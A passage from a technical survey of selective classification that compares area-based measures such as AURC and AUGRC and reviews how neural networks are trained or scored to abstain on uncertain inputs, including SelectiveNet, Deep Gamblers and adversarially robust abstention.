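Normalized AURC and AUROC often agree. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, trained a language network to separate simple from complex sentences, and ranked several confidence scores in five languages by different measures. The rank correlation with AUROC was 0.57 to 0.80 for normalized AURC, but only 0.32 to 0.55 for plain AURC. Reporting both normalized AURC and AUROC therefore provides less independent evidence than it may seem to.

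### AUGRC

Traub and colleagues propose averaging the generalized risk instead, which gives the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC):

AUGRC = (1/N) × [E(1)/N + E(2)/N + … + E(N)/N]

This measure differs from AURC only in its denominator, which is always the size of the whole test set. It is the share of all inputs that get a wrong label, averaged over thresholds. It ranges from 0 to 0.5, and is 0.11 for both A and B.

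Generalized risk is selective risk times coverage, so AUGRC, like AURC, averages selective risk over coverage, but with more weight on high coverages. AURC weights the risk at 1% coverage and the risk at 99% equally.

Traub and colleagues show that AUGRC depends only on accuracy and AUROC. At coverage c, the share of inputs with a wrong label is c minus the share with a correct label. Averaged over all coverages, c is ½. To average the correct share, pick one random input and set the threshold at its confidence score, then pick another and ask whether it gets a correct label. The second prediction is correct with probability acc, the accuracy. Given that, there are two cases:

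- The threshold comes from a correct prediction, with probability acc. The second input then passes half the time.
- The threshold comes from an error, with probability 1 − acc. The second input then passes with probability AUROC.

Subtracting gives

AUGRC = ½ − acc × [½ acc + (1 − acc) × AUROC]

which rearranges to

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

The first term is the extra loss from an imperfect ranking, and the second is the AUGRC of a perfect one. Dividing the first term by acc × (1 − acc) leaves 1 − AUROC, so AUGRC separates accuracy from ranking, which excess AURC does not.

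For A and B, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.04 = 0.10 rather than 0.11, because it assumes that the two random inputs are different. In a test set of ten, they are the same input one time in ten. If that input is an error, it always passes the threshold it sets, whereas the formula counts it as passing half the time. This adds the error rate divided by 2N, or 0.2 / 20 = 0.01. With 10,000 test inputs, the extra term is negligible.

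Franc and colleagues had already defined the same quantity under the name SELE, as a substitute for AURC that is easier to use in training. Traub and colleagues added the argument that it is the better measure in its own right.

### The weight of each error

An error at rank t is in the labelled set at every step from t to N. When s inputs have labels, it adds 1/s to the selective risk. Its total contribution to AURC is therefore

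(1/N) × [1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N]

It adds 1/N to the generalized risk at each of the same N − t + 1 steps, so its contribution to AUGRC is (N − t + 1) / N². (The appendix of Traub and colleagues' paper prints N − t − 1, which would give 0.07 instead of 0.11 for the two systems.) For ten predictions, the contributions are:

| Rank of the error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
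| AURC | 0.293 | 0.193 | 0.143 | 0.110 | 0.085 | 0.065 | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| AUGRC | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A's AURC is 0.293 + 0.010 = 0.303, nearly all of it from the single error at rank 1. B's is 0.149, the sum of two terms that round to 0.085 and 0.065. Under AUGRC, moving an error down one rank always lowers the score by the same amount, so A's badly placed error at rank 1 and its well-placed one balance out.

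The difference between how AURC and AUGRC weight the most confident errors grows with the test set. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that over a whole population, AURC is an error rate that weights each error by −ln(q), where q is the share of inputs with at least as much confidence. An error at the midpoint of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, one at the top 1% mark has 4.6, and one at the top 0.1% mark has 6.9. This weight has no upper limit, while the corresponding AUGRC weight, 1 − q, never exceeds 1.

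If a network makes 400 errors on 10,000 images and ranks them all below every correct prediction, its AURC is about 0.0008. If one of those errors moves to rank 1, it alone contributes 0.00098 to the AURC, more than the other 399 together. The same move raises AUGRC by about an eighth.

### Five requirements

Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for a measure over all thresholds:

- **Task alignment.** The measure responds both to accuracy and to the ranking of errors below correct predictions.
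- **Monotonicity.** Improving accuracy or ranking while the other stays fixed always improves the measure.
- **Ranking interpretability.** The ranking part has a simple meaning, like AUROC's share of correctly ordered pairs.
- **Flexibility in confidence scores.** The measure works with any score, including one from a separate program.
- **Flexibility in errors.** The measure can replace the count of wrong labels with another loss, for example one adjusted for rare classes.

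AUROC does not meet the task alignment requirement because it ignores the classifier's accuracy, and it can be used only when each prediction is either right or wrong. Standard measures of predicted probabilities, such as the Brier score, also penalize miscalibration, which need not affect which inputs the classifier abstains on, and they don't apply to confidence scores that aren't probabilities.

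Some measures violate monotonicity. One is F1-AUC, which Malinin and colleagues proposed in 2021. Higher scores are meant to be better, but Traub and colleagues derive the value for a perfect ranking and find that it peaks at an accuracy of about 56%. By their formula, a classifier with that accuracy scores 0.71, higher than the 0.61 for one that is right on every input.

AURC also fails this requirement. Traub and colleagues show this with 20 predictions, but ten are enough. Suppose system C's only errors are at ranks 4, 5 and 6.

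| System | Ranks of errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| B | 5, 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.11 |
| C | 4, 5, 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

C has lower accuracy and a lower AUROC than A, yet it has the better AURC. This can't happen with AUGRC (lower is better), because it falls whenever accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same. But this property doesn't determine how much each should count. At A's values, raising accuracy by one percentage point lowers AUGRC by about 0.005, while the same increase in AUROC lowers it by only about 0.0016.

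### Thirteen confidence scores on six datasets

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores by AURC and by AUGRC to test whether the choice of measure matters on real data. The six datasets included wildlife photographs, tissue images and photographs of house numbers. They repeated each ranking on 500 random resamples of the test set to check that the differences weren't due to chance. The top three methods differed between the two measures on five of the six datasets.

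The most detailed case compares two scores on CIFAR-10. One came from DeepGamblers, a method that trains a network to output a reservation score for each input. The other came from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off, averages the predicted probabilities, and measures how widely they spread over the classes. The DeepGamblers network had higher accuracy and better AUROC, but the dropout network had better AURC.

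A handful of images caused the reversal. The DeepGamblers network made 446 errors, and its four most confident ones produced the first four peaks in its selective risk, up to a coverage of about 27%. Traub and colleagues found ambiguous and mislabelled test images among the most confident errors of both networks, so some of these predictions may have been correct. Confident predictions that disagree with the test label are a likely place to find labelling mistakes, and AURC gives these cases the most weight.

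The rankings under the two measures differ less at the top. Traub and colleagues also list the ranks on the original test sets, without resampling. The same method, or the same tied group, comes first under both measures on all six of these datasets, and the set of methods in the top three differs on only three datasets.

Some of the difference in rankings between AURC and AUGRC also comes from tuning. In the main comparison, training settings for some methods were selected separately for each measure. On BREEDS, a dataset of everyday object photographs, one DeepGamblers variant ranked seventh by AURC and second by AUGRC. When the settings selected using AUGRC were used for both measures, it ranked first by AURC and second by AUGRC. On CIFAR-10, the DeepGamblers score ranked eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC, whether the settings were selected separately or shared.

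### When a confident error deserves more weight

The criticism that AURC breaks monotonicity depends on using AUROC to define a good ranking. AUROC counts every misordered pair equally, wherever it occurs in the ranking. Under that definition A and B rank equally well, so a measure that scores them differently looks faulty. But AURC rewards every direct improvement. Correcting an error without changing its rank always lowers AURC, and so does swapping an error with a correct prediction ranked below it. C scores better than A only because AURC penalizes one error at the very top more than three in the middle.

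For some uses that is the right judgement. Suppose an archive lets a classifier label only the 20% of documents it is most confident about and leaves the rest to staff. Half of A's labels would be wrong, while B and C would make no errors. AURC ranks A last, which is right for this archive, whereas AUGRC ranks C last. At 80% coverage, however, A has a selective risk of 12.5% and B has 25%, so the AURC ranking would be misleading.

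Because a few confident errors have so much influence on AURC, an evaluator can manage the label problem by inspecting those errors by hand before comparing methods. In the CIFAR-10 case, this would have meant looking at four images for one network and a similar number for the other.

The choice of measure seems to matter less for training. Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks with AURC weights and with SELE weights, which are the same as those of AUGRC. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 network had a final AURC of 0.0497 after ordinary training and 0.0447 after fine-tuning with either set of weights. On CIFAR-100, the AURC weights did slightly better, with an AURC of 0.0653 against 0.0658 for the SELE weights.

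An evaluator who knows roughly which coverages matter can average over those alone, and Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for this. If A and B will label between six and nine of their ten inputs, the average selective risk is 13.6% for A and 27.3% for B, which reverses their order under full AURC. The average generalized risk is 10% for A and 20% for B, although the two are tied under full AUGRC.

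A partial area also limits the weight of confident errors. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2026) that the order among a network's most confident predictions usually means little. They propose a training loss that averages selective risk only over thresholds in the low-confidence region, so every input above that region has the same weight. If the region covers the less confident half of the inputs, the largest weight is about 1.4 rather than unlimited.

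### Small test sets

A single image can change AURC a great deal when the test set is small. With 100 test images and one error, AURC is 0.0001 if the error ranks last and 0.052 if it ranks first. AUGRC is 0.0001 and 0.01 in the same two cases.

In their 2025 study of AURC estimates, Zhou and colleagues trace the problem to the weights. The right weight for an error depends on its rank in the whole population, and a test set gives only a rough idea of that rank. The most confident of 100 predictions might belong to the top 0.1% of the population or only to the top 3%, and the corresponding weights are 6.9 and 3.5. They find that the expected squared error of a weight is roughly

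β / (n(1 − β) + 1)

where n is the sample size and β is the share of the population with lower confidence. With 100 predictions, this is about 0.01 at the midpoint and 0.5 at the top 1% mark. For the single most confident prediction, their exact formula approaches 1.64 as the sample grows, so a larger test set never settles that weight. It does make each prediction a smaller part of the average, which is why the estimate of AURC as a whole still improves.

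The weights are also biased, and tend to be too high for low-confidence inputs and too low for high-confidence ones. In a sample of eight, for instance, the largest possible weight is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8 = 2.7, but an error at the top 1% mark should have a weight of 4.6. A small test set can therefore give too little weight to the high-confidence errors that dominate AURC in a large one.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the error of the AURC estimate shrinks at least as fast as √(ln n / n), where n is the number of test inputs. At this rate, increasing n from 100 to 10,000 reduces the error about sevenfold, compared with tenfold at the usual rate for an average, 1/√n.

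They also split the test sets of two CIFAR datasets, ImageNet and a set of Amazon reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 inputs, and compared each batch's AURC with that of the full test set. Larger batches gave closer estimates. But the full test set is also a sample, so the experiment can't reveal errors that the full set shares with the batches, such as wrong labels.

SELE performed poorly in the same experiments. It was usually well below AURC, and twice SELE was usually above it. Franc and colleagues had claimed that twice SELE is always an upper bound on AURC, but Zhou and colleagues give a counterexample with five predictions. System A is another, since twice 0.11 is less than 0.303. These results show that AUGRC is a bad estimate of AURC, which is expected because they are different quantities, but they don't count against AUGRC as a measure.

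### What an area hides

An area summarises performance over all thresholds, so it doesn't show how the network performs at any particular one. If we again assume that labels between neighbouring thresholds in the 1,000-input example are equally reliable, the network's AURC is 0.016, its AUGRC 0.013 and its AUROC 0.91. An AUGRC of 0.013 means that about 13 of the 1,000 inputs get a wrong label on average over all thresholds, but the number is 2 at the high threshold, 10 at the middle one and 100 with no refusals. A hospital that runs the network at one of these settings needs to know the number of wrong labels at that setting.

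The average also includes coverages that nobody would use. Khallaf and Sharoff consider it impractical to refuse a large share of inputs, so they also tested their confidence scores at refusal rates of 1% to 15%. For a system limited to that range, 85% of the coverages in AURC and AUGRC are irrelevant. How much this distorts the result depends on where the errors are. In the 1,000-input example, the ranges contribute as follows:

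| Coverage | Share of AURC | Share of AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50% | 12% | 4% |
| 50 to 75% | 14% | 12% |
| 75 to 90% | 28% | 29% |
| 90 to 100% | 45% | 55% |

Both areas mostly reflect what happens when the network refuses few inputs. A designer who needs a very low error rate and can accept many refusals cares more about what happens when it refuses many. If the 500 most confident labels contained 4 errors instead of 2, and the next 250 contained 6 instead of 8, the selective risk at the high threshold would double from 0.4% to 0.8%. AURC would rise by only about 15% and AUGRC by about 6%. A method unsuitable for this designer could therefore still rank first in a benchmark by doing slightly better at high coverage.

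In their usual form, all these measures treat errors as equally harmful. Suppose each of the two ten-prediction systems makes one false alarm, given a weight of 1, and misses one cancer, given a weight of 10. A's false alarm is at rank 1 and its missed cancer at rank 10, while B's are at ranks 5 and 6. With these weights, the AUGRC is 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 for A and 0.06 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.56 for B, so the two systems no longer tie and A is much better. Traub and colleagues' requirement of flexibility in errors allows for such weights, but someone has to choose them first, as UtilityBench does for each question. With unequal weights, the formula based on accuracy and AUROC no longer applies.

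The area under a curve depends on which inputs are in the test set. Adding unfamiliar inputs that the classifier should refuse raises the error rate and changes the ranking task, so areas from tests with and without such inputs aren't comparable.

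## How neural networks decide which inputs to refuse

A designer can compute a confidence score from an ordinary network after training, or train the network to refuse inputs. If the largest softmax output were the exact probability that the predicted label is right, no other score could do better, because a threshold on that probability is the best rule for any given number of refusals. Other methods can therefore help only by ranking inputs better than the softmax output does, or by predicting labels more accurately.

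### The softmax score and the margin

The softmax score requires no extra computation, because the network already produces it to choose a label. It also works with any trained classifier that has a softmax layer. Engineers were setting thresholds on network outputs in the 1990s, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces the use of the softmax score in deep networks to papers from 2016 and 2017.

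The main weakness of using the highest softmax output as a confidence score is that wrong labels can get high scores too. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes ConfidNet, a method that tries to estimate a more informative number, the softmax output of the true class. If that output is above 0.5, it must be the largest, so the predicted label is right. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, another class must have a larger output, so the predicted label is wrong. The true class of a new input is unknown, so ConfidNet trains a second network to estimate this output. An accurate classifier makes few errors on its training data, so the second network has few errors to learn from.

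The margin is the largest softmax output minus the second largest, and it takes as little computation as the softmax score. Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020), in *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*, give a small margin as a typical reason to refuse. With two classes the margin is 2p − 1, where p is the larger output, so it ranks inputs as the softmax score does. With more classes the two rankings can differ. Suppose a network with twelve classes gives one photograph 0.50 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog", and gives another 0.45 for "cat" and 0.05 for each of the other eleven classes. The margins are 0.05 and 0.40, so a margin rule refuses the first photograph before the second, and a softmax rule does the opposite. If the outputs are accurate, the softmax score gives the better order, because the first label has a 50% chance of being right and the second 45%. The margin gives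 the better order only if the network's outputs are too low for labels whose rivals are all weak, or too high for labels with one strong rival.

### Several predictions for one input

Monte Carlo dropout scores an input by how much the outputs vary between runs with different parts of the network switched off. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, used 100 runs per image, so each prediction took about 100 times as much computation. On CIFAR-10, dropout did no better than the softmax score, with a selective risk of 1.08% against 1.05% at 80% coverage and 2.92% against 2.89% at 90%. It did better at low coverage on photographs of cats and dogs, with 0.55% against 0.68% at 80%. Dropout is most clearly useful for networks that predict a quantity, such as the strength of concrete, and so have no softmax layer. All the runs share one set of trained weights, so a mistake built into those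 weights can recur in every run without making the outputs vary.

An ensemble is a set of networks that start from different random weights. Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one. One ensemble score is the entropy of the outputs, which is high when they spread over many classes. Pugnana and colleagues note that such measures of spread are hard to relate to the chance of an error, and describe an alternative that averages each network's largest softmax output. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) averages the networks' outputs for each class, then takes the largest average.

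The order of averaging and taking the largest output matters. If one network gives 0.9 to "cat" and another gives 0.9 to "dog", averaging their largest outputs gives 0.9. Averaging class by class gives at most (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5, even if each network puts its remaining 0.1 on the other's choice, so only the class-by-class average reflects the disagreement. Neither method helps when all the networks make the same mistake, which is likely if they learned from the same misleading data.

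Disagreement can also come from copies of a single network, called checkpoints, that an engineer saves during training. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* describes a score by Rabanser and colleagues (2022) that compares the checkpoints' labels for an input with the final network's label. This method needs no extra training, but the engineer must store every checkpoint and run each one on every input. The score will not flag an error that the network learned early and kept, and it will cause needless refusals on inputs that the network learned to label correctly only late in training.

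### Distance from class centres

Sikar and colleagues use all the softmax outputs instead of the largest one or two. They average the outputs for all correct training predictions in a class to get the class centre, which is a list of ten numbers when there are ten classes. For a new input, they measure the straight-line distance between its outputs and the centre of the predicted class, and refuse the input if the distance is too large. Their strictest rule sets each class's threshold at the smallest distance of any wrong training prediction. The method adds negligible computation.

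The distance behaves like a mixture of the softmax score and the margin. In their networks, each centre lies close to the point where one class has an output of 1 and the rest have 0. An input whose largest output is 0.5 is 0.71 from that point if one other class has the remaining 0.5, but only 0.53 away if nine other classes share it equally. Both inputs have a softmax score of 0.5, but the distance rule refuses the first one sooner. One handwritten 6, with outputs of 0.495 for "6" and 0.491 for "5", was about 0.70 from both centres.

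On the 60,000 MNIST training images, the reported ratios imply about 920 errors at the loosest threshold and 87 at the tightest, which refused about 4,900 images. The tightest threshold therefore refused roughly five correct outputs for each error it avoided. The centres were calculated from these same images, so results on new images could be worse. Sikar and colleagues don't compare the distance with the softmax score, so it is unclear whether the distance ranks errors any better. The method performed worst on handwritten letters. Even at the tightest threshold, the digit network accepted 38.7% of them as digits, because a "z" can produce almost the same outputs as a typical 2.

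### SelectiveNet

SelectiveNet trains the labels and the refusals together. Its shared layers feed three output parts, or heads. One gives the label, one gives a selection score g between 0 and 1, and one gives a second label that only matters during training. With ℓ for the loss on an input's first label and c for the target coverage, the main part of the training loss is

(average of g × ℓ) / (average of g) + λ × max(0, c − average of g)²

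The first term is a smooth version of selective risk. The network can lower it by labelling inputs better or by giving hard inputs a low g. The second term penalizes coverage below the target, with a weight λ that Geifman and El-Yaniv set to 32. Suppose four inputs have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.1. Accepting them all gives a first term of 0.6, and refusing the last one lowers it to 0.1. Refusing it is better if the target is 75%, because there is no penalty, but with a target of 100% the penalty is 32 × 0.25² = 2, so accepting all four is better.

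This loss pushes misclassified outputs into the unassured group until the network refuses a fraction 1 − c of inputs. It doesn't reward coverage above the target, so it puts no direct pressure on the network to refuse less. It also does little to train the network to label refused inputs correctly, and in a map of the network's internal features, refused images of different classes are mixed together. The withheld labels are therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary network would have predicted. The third head is trained with an ordinary loss on every input, which keeps the shared layers from learning only from the easy images.

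The coverage on new images can miss the target. A network trained for 75% coverage labelled 80.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images. A softmax threshold that accepted 75% of the training images missed by more, accepting 64.2% of the test images. Choosing the threshold on separate images, which need no labels, largely corrects this for both methods.

SelectiveNet may require a new network for each coverage target, although matching the target helps only a little. At 80% coverage, a network trained for 90% had a selective risk of 0.79%, slightly below the 0.86% of the one trained for 80%. The mismatch mattered more at 70% coverage, where the network trained for 90% had a selective risk of 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for the one trained for 70%.

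### An extra output for abstaining

Deep Gamblers, which Liu and colleagues published in 2019, adds a "reserve" output to the K classes. The name comes from a gambler who can bet on several horses or keep some money back. With p_y for the output of the true class, r for the reserve and o for a payoff that the designer chooses, the loss is

−log(p_y + r / o)

The network divides its probability between the classes and an option to abstain. The loss function counts probability on the correct class in full, probability on abstention at 1/o of its value, where o is a parameter, and probability on a wrong class as zero. The loss is infinite if the network puts all its probability on a wrong class, so placing some on abstention protects it against confident errors. Lowering o gives abstention more weight, which moves both correct and misclassified outputs into the unassured group.

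The best split follows from setting the slope of the expected loss to zero. For payoffs between 1 and 2, the network should put everything in reserve if its likeliest class has a probability q below 1/o. Otherwise the best reserve is

r = o(1 − q) / (o − 1)

With o = 1.25, the ideal reserve is 1 up to q = 0.8, which is 1/o, and then falls steadily as q rises, to 0.5 at q = 0.9 and 0.2 at q = 0.96. Above 1/o, it therefore ranks inputs in the same order as an ideal softmax score, so the extra output can help only by changing what the network learns.

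The payoff stays the same for all training images. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, instead adjust the pressure to abstain for each image. Their loss is

−[t × log p_y + (1 − t) × log p_a]

where p_a is the output of the abstention class and t starts at 1. After each pass through the data, t becomes 0.99 times its old value plus 0.01 times the network's current output for the given label. If that output stayed at 0.2, t would fall to about 0.49 after 100 passes. About half of the pressure would then be towards abstaining on the image instead of memorising its label. Easy images keep t close to 1 and train the network almost as usual, so the method aims its refusals at images that the network repeatedly finds hard, including mislabelled ones.

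According to Pugnana and colleagues, Feng and colleagues (2023) argue that an extra class can make a network overfit the easier examples, and they add a term for the average entropy of the outputs to counter this. *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification* (2024) works on the network's internal features instead. It proves a bound on a selective classifier's error that shrinks as the features within each class become more alike, which is a reason to train for this similarity.

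### One region per class

For each class, Gangrade and colleagues look for the largest region of inputs that contains few inputs from other classes. The classifier refuses everything outside these regions. In their example, inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, and an input at x belongs to the first class with probability x. If 1% of all inputs may get a wrong label, the classifier can label only the outer tenth at each end, for a coverage of 20%. Allowing 4% raises the coverage to 40%.

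The regions of inputs assigned to different classes must not overlap, which is hard to enforce in training. One-sided prediction drops this requirement, so each class becomes a separate problem. Gangrade and colleagues prove that this reduces coverage by at most 2ε, where ε is the permitted share of wrong labels among all inputs. In their experiments, the regions overlapped on at most 0.09% of inputs.

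For each class k with softmax output f_k, the training loss has two parts:

- the average of −log f_k over inputs that belong to the class
- the average of −log(1 − f_k) over inputs that don't, multiplied by a weight

The first part of the training objective pulls inputs into their own class's region, which produces more correct outputs and fewer refusals. The second part pushes inputs from other classes out of that region, which reduces misclassifications. Training increases a class's weight as long as the class has more false positives than allowed. The trained network returns the class with the largest softmax output if that output reaches a threshold. This is the ordinary softmax rule, applied to a network trained differently.

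### Refusing under attack

The network in *Playing it Safe* that got 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images right, 1.8% wrong and abstained on 30% was trained to resist attacks. An attacker can sometimes change a network's label by altering an image too slightly for people to notice. CARL, the training method, teaches the network to label ordinary images correctly and to either label altered ones correctly or refuse them. It sums two main losses, −log p_y on the ordinary image and λ times −log(p_y + p_a) on the altered one, where p_y is the probability given to the correct label and p_a the probability given to abstaining. The second is the Deep Gamblers loss with a payoff of 1, so abstaining on an altered image reduces it as much as labelling the image correctly. Abstaining on an ordinary image still raises the first loss, because it takes probability away from the correct label.

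The paper compares CARL with a network that was trained on altered images but never refuses, and with a version of that network that refuses images close to a boundary between classes. The last column shows the share of images that an attacker could alter to make the network return a wrong label.

| Network | Correct | Misclassified | Unassured | Open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuses | 77.1% | 22.9% | 0% | 50.9% |
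| Refuses near the boundary | 62.9% | 7.0% | 30.1% | 29.2% |
| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 82.1% | 14.2% | 3.7% | 55.2% |
| CARL, λ = 1 | 68.2% | 1.8% | 30.0% | 35.8% |
| CARL, λ = 4 | 54.3% | 0.4% | 45.3% | 13.9% |

CARL at λ = 1 produces 8.9 points fewer correct outputs and 21.1 points fewer errors than the network that never refuses. It also outperforms the boundary rule on ordinary images at the same refusal rate, but is more vulnerable to attack. The boundary rule is slow because it has to attack every incoming image to measure how close it is to the boundary.

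The network that classified 68.2% of images correctly, misclassified 1.8% and left 30% unassured has low accuracy because it was trained to resist attacks. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested an ordinary network without that training, and it classified 93.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when it refused none. With a softmax threshold at 70% coverage, it classified about 69.7% correctly, misclassified 0.3% and left 30% unassured. So even in 2019, a plain network with a threshold did better on ordinary images.

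### Does training to refuse beat the softmax score?

No trained method has reliably beaten the softmax score across independent comparisons. The papers that introduced the methods do report gains. Huang and colleagues list these selective risks on CIFAR-10, with the figures for rival methods copied from the original papers:

| Coverage | Softmax score | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
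|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% | 6.05% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% | 1.93% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 0.66% | 0.67% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 0.43% | 0.34% |

At low coverage, the methods differ by only a few errors. At 70% coverage, the softmax score makes about 29 errors on 7,000 labelled images and SelectiveNet about 22. Part of the advantage of self-adaptive training comes from labelling images more accurately, since it makes 74 fewer errors per 10,000 images even when it refuses none. Its ranking also looks better. At 80% coverage, about 9% of its original errors remain, compared with 12% for the softmax score.

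Gangrade and colleagues trained the methods again on a different type of network and tuned SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers over 40 settings each. The table shows the coverage on CIFAR-10 when wrong labels make up about the stated share of all images:

| | Softmax score | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | One-sided prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at 2% wrong | 75.1% | 73.0% | 74.2% | 80.6% |
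| Coverage at 1% wrong | 67.2% | 64.5% | 66.4% | 74.0% |
| Coverage at 0.5% wrong | 59.3% | 57.6% | 57.8% | 64.1% |
| Error rate with no refusals | 9.58% | 11.07% | 10.81% | 9.74% |

Across three datasets and three error levels, SelectiveNet had higher coverage than the softmax score in one of the nine cases, Deep Gamblers in four, and one-sided prediction in all nine. At the strictest error level on CIFAR-10, one-sided prediction produced 6,359 correct, 51 misclassified and 3,590 unassured outputs per 10,000 images, compared with 5,877, 53 and 4,070 for the softmax score.

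The win over the softmax score needs independent confirmation, because the softmax results are odd. The first 480 or so refusals on CIFAR-10 included 84 errors, while the next 470 included 222. With a good score, the earliest refusals contain the highest share of errors, and Gangrade and colleagues call the shape of the curve curious. They also chose the best of 30 training settings for their own method but tuned only the threshold for the softmax score.

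Pugnana and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets. Earlier studies had compared at most seven methods on at most ten datasets. No method was clearly best, and most did not differ significantly. The best choice depended on whether the user cared most about selective risk, meeting the coverage target, refusing inputs evenly across classes or handling unfamiliar inputs.

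Feng and colleagues proposed separating the effect of training from that of the refusal output by keeping the specially trained network but ranking its predictions by the softmax score. If the results improve, the refusal output did not cause the gain. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) repeats this test and reports that the softmax score does better than the original refusal scores of SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers on CIFAR-100. Its own method uses the softmax score to guide the refusal output during training. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, that output beat both older networks even when they used the softmax score. This shows that a refusal output can be useful, but comparing it with two other specially trained networks can't show that it beats the softmax score of an ordinary one.

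The softmax score can be improved. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) fitted a small extra network on held-out images to predict the main network's loss. On StanfordCars, a set of car photographs, these predictions improved considerably on the softmax score, with or without temperature scaling, and somewhat on self-adaptive training. Where the extra network did not help, the paper concludes that the existing ranking was effectively optimal. The extra network might also have failed to help because it was too weak or had too few errors to learn from.

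## Why real classifiers withhold more correct predictions than they need to

The network in the 1,000-input example withholds 160 correct predictions to catch 90 of its 100 errors. An ideal confidence score would rank every correct prediction above every wrong one, so the network could withhold all 100 wrong predictions and keep all 900 correct ones.

The ideal accuracy-coverage curve shows the accuracy on labelled inputs that a classifier would have with such a score. If it is right on a share a of all inputs when it never refuses, its ideal accuracy at coverage c is

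- 1, if c is at most a
- a / c, if c is above a

Up to coverage a, the classifier can label correct predictions only. Beyond that, it has to let errors in. The gap is the ideal accuracy minus the real one:

| Threshold | Coverage | Ideal accuracy | Real accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Low | 90% | 100% | 95.6% | 4.4 |
| Middle | 75% | 100% | 98.7% | 1.3 |
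| High | 50% | 100% | 99.6% | 0.4 |

At 75% coverage, even the ideal score would withhold 150 correct predictions, because there are only 100 errors to withhold. But with that score, coverage would not need to go below 90%, where every error is already withheld. The excess AURC is the gap between the real and ideal scores' error rates on accepted predictions, averaged over all coverages. It is about 0.011 here.

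*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser's doctoral thesis, notes that a score can reach the ideal curve if it perfectly separates correct from incorrect predictions. But some errors can't be detected from the input, so for many tasks no such score exists.

### Five sources of the gap

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) derive a five-term upper bound on the gap.

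The label-noise term is the error rate that the best possible classifier would have on the labelled inputs. A smudged digit might be a 1 on some forms and a 7 on others, so even that classifier gets some of them wrong. Suppose the best label for every input has a 90% chance of being right. A network that always gives this label is 90% accurate, but no score can separate the wrong tenth from the rest. Catching 90 of the 100 errors in 1,000 inputs would then mean refusing 900 inputs, 810 of them correct. Having several people label each input shows how much noise there is, and correcting careless labels removes part of it. Reducing the rest takes more information about each input, such as a sharper scan.

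Limits of the model class add errors that a better classifier would avoid. A straight line can't separate two interlocking crescents, so a classifier restricted to straight lines mislabels some points at the tips. Some of these points lie far from the line, where its confidence is high, so thresholding on confidence won't filter them out. This term is the extra error rate on labelled inputs compared with the best possible classifier, although the formula printed in the paper doesn't quite match that definition, since it can be above zero even for the best possible classifier. The remedies are a larger network, pre-training on other data, or training the network to imitate a stronger one.

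Ranking error arises when the classifier labels less reliable inputs and abstains on more reliable ones. For example, suppose a classifier labels half of 200 inputs, and its labels have a 95% chance of being right on 100 of them and a 75% chance on the other 100. A perfect ranking gives 95% accuracy. If the score puts 20 of the less reliable labels in place of 20 reliable ones, accuracy falls to 91%, and the ranking term is 4 points. The remedy is a score that uses more information about the input or the network.

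Finite data make both the threshold and the measured gap imprecise. If an engineer sets the threshold on m held-out inputs, the real coverage typically differs from its target c by about √(c(1 − c) / m). For a target of 75%, using more held-out data reduces this error from 4.3 percentage points with 100 inputs to 0.4 with 10,000.

The last term covers imperfect training and changes in the data. Training may stop before reaching the best weights, or a hospital may buy a scanner whose images differ from those used in training. Better training schedules help with the first problem, and training on images from the new scanner helps with the second. Rabanser and Papernot also include tied scores in this term. If a program rounds scores to one decimal place, it can no longer rank the predictions that round to 1.0. Storing the scores at full precision would prevent this.

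The five terms overlap, so their sum can exceed the gap. In the 200-input example, overall accuracy is 85%, so the ideal accuracy at 50% coverage is 100% and the gap is 9 points. If the classifier always gives the best possible label, the noise term alone is 9 points and the ranking term adds 4, for a total of 13. Poor ranking means the classifier accepts noisier inputs, which raises the noise term, so the bound includes those 4 points twice. The terms therefore don't divide the gap into exact shares.

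We can't identify the source from the three-way count either. If all labels between two neighbouring thresholds in the 1,000-input example are equally reliable, no score could do better with these labels, and the 160 withheld correct predictions result from noise or the model class. A better score would help only if something in the inputs or the network distinguished those predictions from the errors around them.

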